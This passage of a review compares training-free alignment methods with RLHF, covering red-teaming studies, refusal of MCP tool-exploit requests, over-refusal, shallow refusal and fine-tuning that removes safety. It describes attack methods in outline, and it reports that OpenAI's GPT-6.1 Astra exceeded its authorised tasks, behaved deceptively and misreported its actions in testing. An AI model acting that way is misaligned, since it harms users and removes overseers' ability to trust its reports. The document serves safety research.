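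The starting model's strength also matters, because a prompt works only if the model can carry out its instructions. On AIME, GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's score by 10 points but Qwen3-8B's by less than five, while GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's by almost 11. A stronger model may more often turn general advice about mathematics into a correct solution, whereas a weaker one needs training. This explanation is only plausible, since the comparison covers just 30 problems and two models. It suggests that medical training would be hard to replace with a prompt in a four-billion-weight model.

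A small model may also struggle to follow many rules at once. If it follows each of 12 rules 95% of the time, independently, it follows all of them in 54% of its answers. At 80% per rule, it follows all of them in only 7%. Rubric training rewards the model's total score across the rules and gives it thousands of chances to practise combining them. A prompt can list all 12, but adding a rule may make the model neglect another. GEPA produced its smallest improvement on IFBench, the test closest to this problem.

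### Long tasks with tools

An AI agent may take dozens of actions before it learns whether it has succeeded, so a single final score gives reinforcement learning little information about which action caused a failure. Adding a reward for each turn can lower performance if those rewards are poorly designed. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues, 2026) reports a drop of up to 14 points for an agent trained on simulated customer service. Written feedback can identify the step that went wrong, which should help a method that learns through the prompt.

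*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared learning in the prompt with learning in the weights on four kinds of long task. The agent, based on Qwen3.5-9B, fixed 22 bugs in a Python library, completed 21 tasks with file management software, made 22 measurements in a simulated laboratory and repaired 44 faulty database queries. Tasks of the same kind shared an environment, so an agent could learn from one task how a database was organised and use this in the next.

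Each agent worked through the tasks in sequence, making 16 attempts at a time. Its score counted only the first 16 attempts at each task, which it made before it could learn anything from that task. The main training-free method put complete records of earlier attempts, including the feedback, in the prompt. This is simpler than GEPA because it doesn't summarise the records or rewrite the instructions. GRPO instead updated a small set of added weights after each round. Mirtaheri and colleagues repeated the experiment with five different task orders.

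| Method | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| No learning between tasks | 28.8% |
| Best way of keeping past attempts in the prompt | 49.4% |
| The same, with GRPO | 51.6% |

Putting past attempts in the prompt gave a larger gain than any other method used alone. GRPO added only 2.2 points to the best version, but it raised the average with all four ways of choosing which attempts to keep, so the benefit is probably real. The design somewhat favours the prompt, because one round on each of the 22 bugs gives GRPO only 352 attempts to learn from, while a model can use a single record as soon as it appears in the prompt. A longer training run might narrow the gap.

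The agents' behaviour suggests why the combination worked best. With past attempts in the prompt, agents looked up less information about their environment and finished sooner. But they often failed to inspect the current problem or check their work, perhaps because they relied too heavily on what had worked before. Base models prompted with URIAL similarly copied the form of its examples too closely. Training the agents with GRPO as well restored much of the checking without bringing back the unnecessary lookups.

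The experiment also included a method that trains weights on written feedback. The agent learns to make the predictions it would have made if it had already seen a successful attempt or the feedback on its own attempt. Adding this method to the prompt-based ones had mixed effects. Written feedback is therefore not enough to make weight training reliable, which weakens the idea that GEPA beat GRPO only because it received better feedback.

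The ranking may not hold for every task. Mirtaheri and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Fallah and colleagues in which weight updates beat learning in the prompt on an adversarial test of instruction-following. Long prompts also take more computation to run. In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (2026), agents that learned in the prompt read 2.7 times as many tokens as weight-trained agents on writing tasks, and 8.5 times as many on data visualisation. The prompt-trained agents' answers were also 20% and 6% longer than the original agent's, respectively, while the weight-trained agents' answers were slightly shorter.

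## Refusing harmful requests under attack

Two systems with the same average quality can respond very differently to someone trying to make them cause harm. Developers test for this by red teaming, where people or programs try to provoke harmful output. In a 2022 red-teaming study, a prompt gave no measurable protection, while choosing among sampled answers worked at least as well as RLHF. In 2026, a more elaborate prompt outperformed two kinds of preference training on most of the models tested.

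### Anthropic's red-teaming study

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic asked 324 US crowdworkers to talk to an AI assistant and make it behave badly. They made 38,961 attempts. Anthropic randomly assigned the workers to four kinds of model, each in three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion weights), without telling them which one they were attacking.

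| Model | How it worked | Attacks | Harmlessness score as size increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Base model with one example conversation in its prompt | 5,152 | Flat |
| Prompted | Base model with 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour | 21,957 | Flat |
| Rejection sampling | Prompted model, with a preference model selecting from 16 answers | 3,981 | Flat, but high at every size |
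| RLHF | Prompted model trained to score highly under the same preference model | 7,871 | Rose, and equalled rejection sampling at 52 billion |

The preference model is a reward model that Anthropic trained partly on the workers' judgements of which of two answers was more harmful. "Rejection sampling" here means best-of-16, except that the system returned the two best answers instead of one. The study therefore compares selection with RLHF using the same starting model and reward model, though both methods needed preference data.

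Ganguli and colleagues measured the success of attacks in two ways. After each conversation, the worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). The preference model also scored each of the assistant's replies for harmlessness, and the lowest score became the result for the conversation. On average, workers reported success about 35% of the time.

The 14-example prompt made no discernible difference to the workers' success. This surprised Ganguli and colleagues, because the prompt had worked well in Anthropic's earlier tests on a fixed set of questions, especially with the largest models. They suggest the fixed questions were less adversarial than a conversation with a determined person. A prompt can evidently do well on a standard safety test but give little protection against people who change their approach when an attempt fails.

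Rejection sampling was the hardest to attack at every model size, according to the workers' ratings. RLHF matched it at the largest size on the preference model's harmlessness score. But the workers' ratings showed no clear trend with size for any kind of model, so the evidence that RLHF improved with size comes from the preference model, whose score the RLHF models were trained to raise.

Selection works only if the model still writes some safe answers under attack. If an attack makes 90% of a model's answers harmful, even a perfect selector choosing from 16 samples would have no safe answer to pick 18.5% of the time. If the attack makes 99% harmful, this rises to 85%. Anthropic's test was harder than ordinary best-of-16 because workers saw two answers at each turn and chose the more harmful one, so both had to be safe. In the 90% case, a batch of 16 has fewer than two safe answers 51% of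 the time.

The success ratings are noisy. When reviewers rated 1,000 of the conversations again, their agreement was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It rose to 0.49 when Ganguli and colleagues reduced the ratings to success or failure. About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks, but adjusting for each worker's skill did not change the main results. Models using rejection sampling or RLHF still gave many harmful answers, and Anthropic's staff found other kinds of attack that worked but do not appear in the data. The models are very old, so the comparison between methods is more informative than the success rates.

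### RAG-Pref: good and bad examples for each request

A model that can use tools can cause harm through its actions as well as its words. The model context protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic, connects language models to tools and data. In *Training-Free Refusal of MCP Exploits via Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Halloran (2026) studied requests for harmful actions made without the wording that usually triggers a refusal. Many models had been through extensive safety training, but none of the five he tested refused more than 35% of these requests.

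Halloran's method, RAG-Pref, builds on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which looks up relevant text and adds it to the prompt. For each request, RAG-Pref searches one collection of preferred responses and another of dispreferred ones for the closest matches. It then prompts the model to follow the preferred examples and avoid the dispreferred ones.

Halloran built the collections by using GPT-4o to turn public reports of software vulnerabilities into 1,150 attack requests. He kept 115 for testing, paired the rest with refusals, and added the same number of harmless requests. He also trained each model on this data with DPO and with SafeDPO, its safety variant. Neither is strictly RLHF, and the test has no PPO baseline. The table gives the percentage of attacks refused, averaged over ten answers to each attack. It also includes OPAD, which amplifies the effect of a written principle.

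| Model | Unmodified | DPO | SafeDPO | OPAD | RAG-Pref | RAG-Pref and SafeDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 32 | 45 | 47 | | 63 | 75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35 | 43 | 45 | 43 | 95 | 97 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 | 31 | 40 | 59 | 28 | 88 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 14 | 15 | 13 | 44 | 59 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 16 | 18 | 19 | 41 | 64 | 64 |

RAG-Pref beat both kinds of training on four of the five models, often by a wide margin. On the smallest model, it did slightly worse than DPO and clearly worse than SafeDPO, perhaps because a model with one billion weights makes poor use of a long prompt. That model refused 88% of attacks with SafeDPO and RAG-Pref combined, so training and retrieval can complement each other.

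The conference abstract of *Leveraging RAG for Training-Free Alignment of LLMs*, which ICLR listed in 2026, gives the improvement as 3.7-fold. That figure is for RAG-Pref combined with a model trained with DPO or SafeDPO. RAG-Pref alone roughly tripled the unmodified models' refusal rates.

It is unclear why training did so badly on the same data. Halloran tried ten versions of the DPO loss on the smallest Llama model, and none beat the standard one. Training the 14-billion-parameter model for longer did not help either. The bad examples matter. Ordinary RAG, which retrieves only the preferred responses, made two of the models refuse less often than they did with no examples.

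Setting up RAG-Pref takes far less computation than training a model. On the 14-billion-weight model, DPO training took 13.3 hours, while preparing RAG-Pref's collections took about six seconds. Running the test then took 1.4 hours with the DPO model, 1.8 with RAG-Pref and 5.4 with OPAD. At those rates, DPO's total time, including training, would match RAG-Pref's after about 33 runs of the test.

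The test covers a narrow range of attacks. All of them involve ten tools for handling files, and the same process wrote both the stored attacks and the test attacks. RAG-Pref could therefore find close matches for most test requests, which it might not do for a new kind of attack. Halloran did not test attackers who know what the collections contain, and lists this as future work.

Halloran did compare RAG-Pref with RLHF on ordinary chat. All the models below started from the same fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, and RAG-Pref retrieved its examples from the preference dataset used to train the DPO and PPO versions.

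| Version | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14.2 | 5.74 |
| Supervised fine-tuning with RAG-Pref | 14.5 | 6.01 |
| DPO | 14.5 | 6.00 |
| PPO | 18.3 | 6.22 |
| PPO with RAG-Pref | 28.6 | 6.49 |

RAG-Pref matched a weak DPO run but did not match PPO. It raised the fine-tuned model's win rate by only 0.3 points and the PPO model's by 10 points, which suggests that preference training helped the model use the examples. RAG-Pref's strong result on one kind of attack therefore does not mean that it can replace RLHF in general.

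### Ten answers to the same request

An average refusal rate can make a system look safer than it is, because one completed attack may be enough to do serious damage. *MCP Safety Training* (Halloran, 2025), an earlier version of this work, also reported a strict refusal rate, which counts an attack as refused only if the model refuses it in all ten answers.

Llama-3.1-8B with both DPO and RAG-Pref refused 97% of the time on average, but its strict rate, the share of attacks it refused in all ten answers, was 79.8%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B with RAG-Pref alone had an average refusal rate of 64.3% and a strict rate of 19.3%.

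If the DeepSeek model refused every attack with an independent probability of 64.3%, it would refuse all ten times in only 1.2% of cases. Its strict rate is higher than that, so it must refuse some attacks reliably and others rarely. The average doesn't show this difference, which matters to a developer deciding what to fix.

Across eight models, Halloran reports average strict rates of 6.7% with DPO, 12.2% with RAG-Pref and 24.1% with both. The DPO figure can't be an ordinary average, because two of the individual results, 34% and 23.9%, would alone bring it above 7%. The results for individual models are more reliable, and among these DPO's best strict rate was 34%, compared with 73.4% for RAG-Pref.

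### The cost of refusing too much

A model that refused every request would pass all of these attack tests, so a fair comparison also measures over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, for both trained and training-free methods.

Even a low rate of over-refusal affects many people, because most requests are harmless. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a new defence raises the share of harmful requests refused from 50% to 90% but also refuses 2% of harmless requests, all of which the old system answered. Out of a million requests, it would refuse 400 more harmful ones and 19,980 more harmless ones, or about 50 harmless requests for each additional harmful one.

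Both training-free alignment and RLHF can make a model's answers less harmful but also less helpful. Ganguli and colleagues thought that rejection sampling was often harmless because its answers were evasive. The Llama-2 model that refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery had learned the same fault through RLHF. Guided decoding with ARGS also made answers more harmless but less helpful than the starting model's.

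In Halloran's 2025 tests, every model accepted nearly all of the 171 harmless requests, with or without RAG-Pref. This is encouraging, but the harmless requests may have been easy to tell apart from the attacks, because Claude wrote them to illustrate ordinary uses of each tool, while the attacks came from vulnerability reports. A harder test would use legitimate requests that closely resemble attacks, such as those a system administrator might make during routine work on sensitive files. The 2026 version measures helpfulness only through general chat tests.

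### Why prompts and filters are fragile

The model receives the developer's prompt and the user's message as one sequence of text. A user can write instructions that conflict with the developer's, and the model has to prioritize one over the other. RAG-Pref has another weakness, because the user's words determine which examples it retrieves. If a request is unlike anything in the collections, the retrieved examples may not help.

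A reward model or detector outside the language model does not depend on the language model following instructions. Users of a hosted service cannot switch it off, although it can make mistakes. Anyone who downloads the language model's weights can run them without the reward model or detector. Best-of-N and reward-guided decoding therefore protect a hosted service much better than an openly released model.

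Copying a model's weights preserves its trained refusal, but further training can remove it. Qi, Panda and colleagues found that a short training run on harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. A modified training objective kept the rate under 5% in a similar test. This helps a company that offers fine-tuning as a service, because it can choose the objective, but someone who has the weights can use a different one.

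### Refusal in the first few tokens

A trained model's refusals can be fragile even without further training. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. Llama-2-7B-chat opened with one of two stock refusal phrases on 96.1% of 330 harmful requests.

One experiment tested how much a model's safety depends on starting its answers with a refusal phrase. The Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When a refusal phrase was added to the start of its answers, that rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording. The trained chat model's rate was zero. A few words therefore gave the base model most of the chat model's apparent safety, though they would also make it refuse harmless requests.

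The probability of a harmful answer shows how training can produce the same effect. Let h₁ be the answer's first token and h₂ the rest. Then

P(harmful answer) = P(h₁) · P(h₂ given h₁)

Training can bring the probability of a harmful answer close to zero by lowering only P(h₁). If P(h₁) falls from 0.5 to 0.001 while P(h₂ given h₁) stays at 0.8, the probability of a harmful answer falls from 40% to 0.08%. But if an answer gets past its opening without a refusal, the rest is as likely to be harmful as before. Qi and colleagues compared trained models with their base models on harmful answers and found the largest differences in the first few tokens.

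They attribute this to how developers train models. People who write example answers for supervised fine-tuning rarely include one that starts to help and then refuses. In RLHF, the reward model scores answers written by the model being trained. Once nearly all of these begin with a refusal, the model receives almost no penalty for what it would write after a different opening. The KL penalty also does not encourage changes beyond the opening.

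Training can partly fix the problem. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 256 safety examples in which the answer starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal, along with ordinary questions to keep the model helpful. The table shows how often three kinds of attack succeeded on the 330 requests.

| Kind of attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of whether refusal extends beyond the opening | 42.1% to 57.0% | 2.8% to 4.5% |
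| Automatically optimised requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Changes to the sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The repair made all three kinds of attack less effective, but optimised requests still succeeded nearly one time in five. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) ranked preference pairs by how well the untrained model distinguished safe answers from unsafe ones, then trained with DPO from the easiest pairs to the hardest. Across three models, this lowered the success rate of five kinds of attack by an average of 16.5 points compared with standard DPO. Refusal also extended further into the answer. The trained models almost never refused the harmless questions in XSTest, which are written to look dangerous.

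Kumar and colleagues also found problems in the data used to train many baselines. According to GPT-4o-mini, 82.2% of the preferred answers in the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset were unsafe, because the dataset only records which of two answers is safer. In the HH-RLHF conversations they checked, 87.2% of the rejected answers were safe. Several baselines in earlier comparisons, including the PPO and DPO models compared with Linear Alignment, were trained on HH-RLHF, so they may have learned less about refusal than they could have from cleaner data.

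Training-free methods can also help a trained model refuse after it has started answering. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn into a partly written answer, then examines the model's internal state at that point. This state distinguishes harmful from harmless answers more clearly as the answer gets longer. The model therefore still represents the harm even when it is no longer refusing, and software can use that signal to restore the refusal. But the method relies on the model having already learned to recognise harm, so it supplements safety training rather than replacing it.

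### When the trained model falls short

Extensive training does not guarantee that a model is safe enough to release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that during the company's testing the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking for new instructions. It also behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, and in some tests it did not accurately report what it had done.

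Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that, despite these problems, the model had improved at finishing tasks without stopping early. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the difficulty of keeping an agent within its limits while letting it work through obstacles. The trade-off resembles over-refusal, since an agent is of little use if it asks permission at every step but may do something its user would have forbidden if it never asks.

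The press reports give no failure rates and do not show which part of OpenAI's training caused the problem. They do show that a leading developer's trained model can fail the developer's own safety standard, so a training-free method could match a trained model and still be unsafe. In Halloran's tests, a method that only equalled the best DPO or SafeDPO result would have failed to refuse 53% of the attacks.
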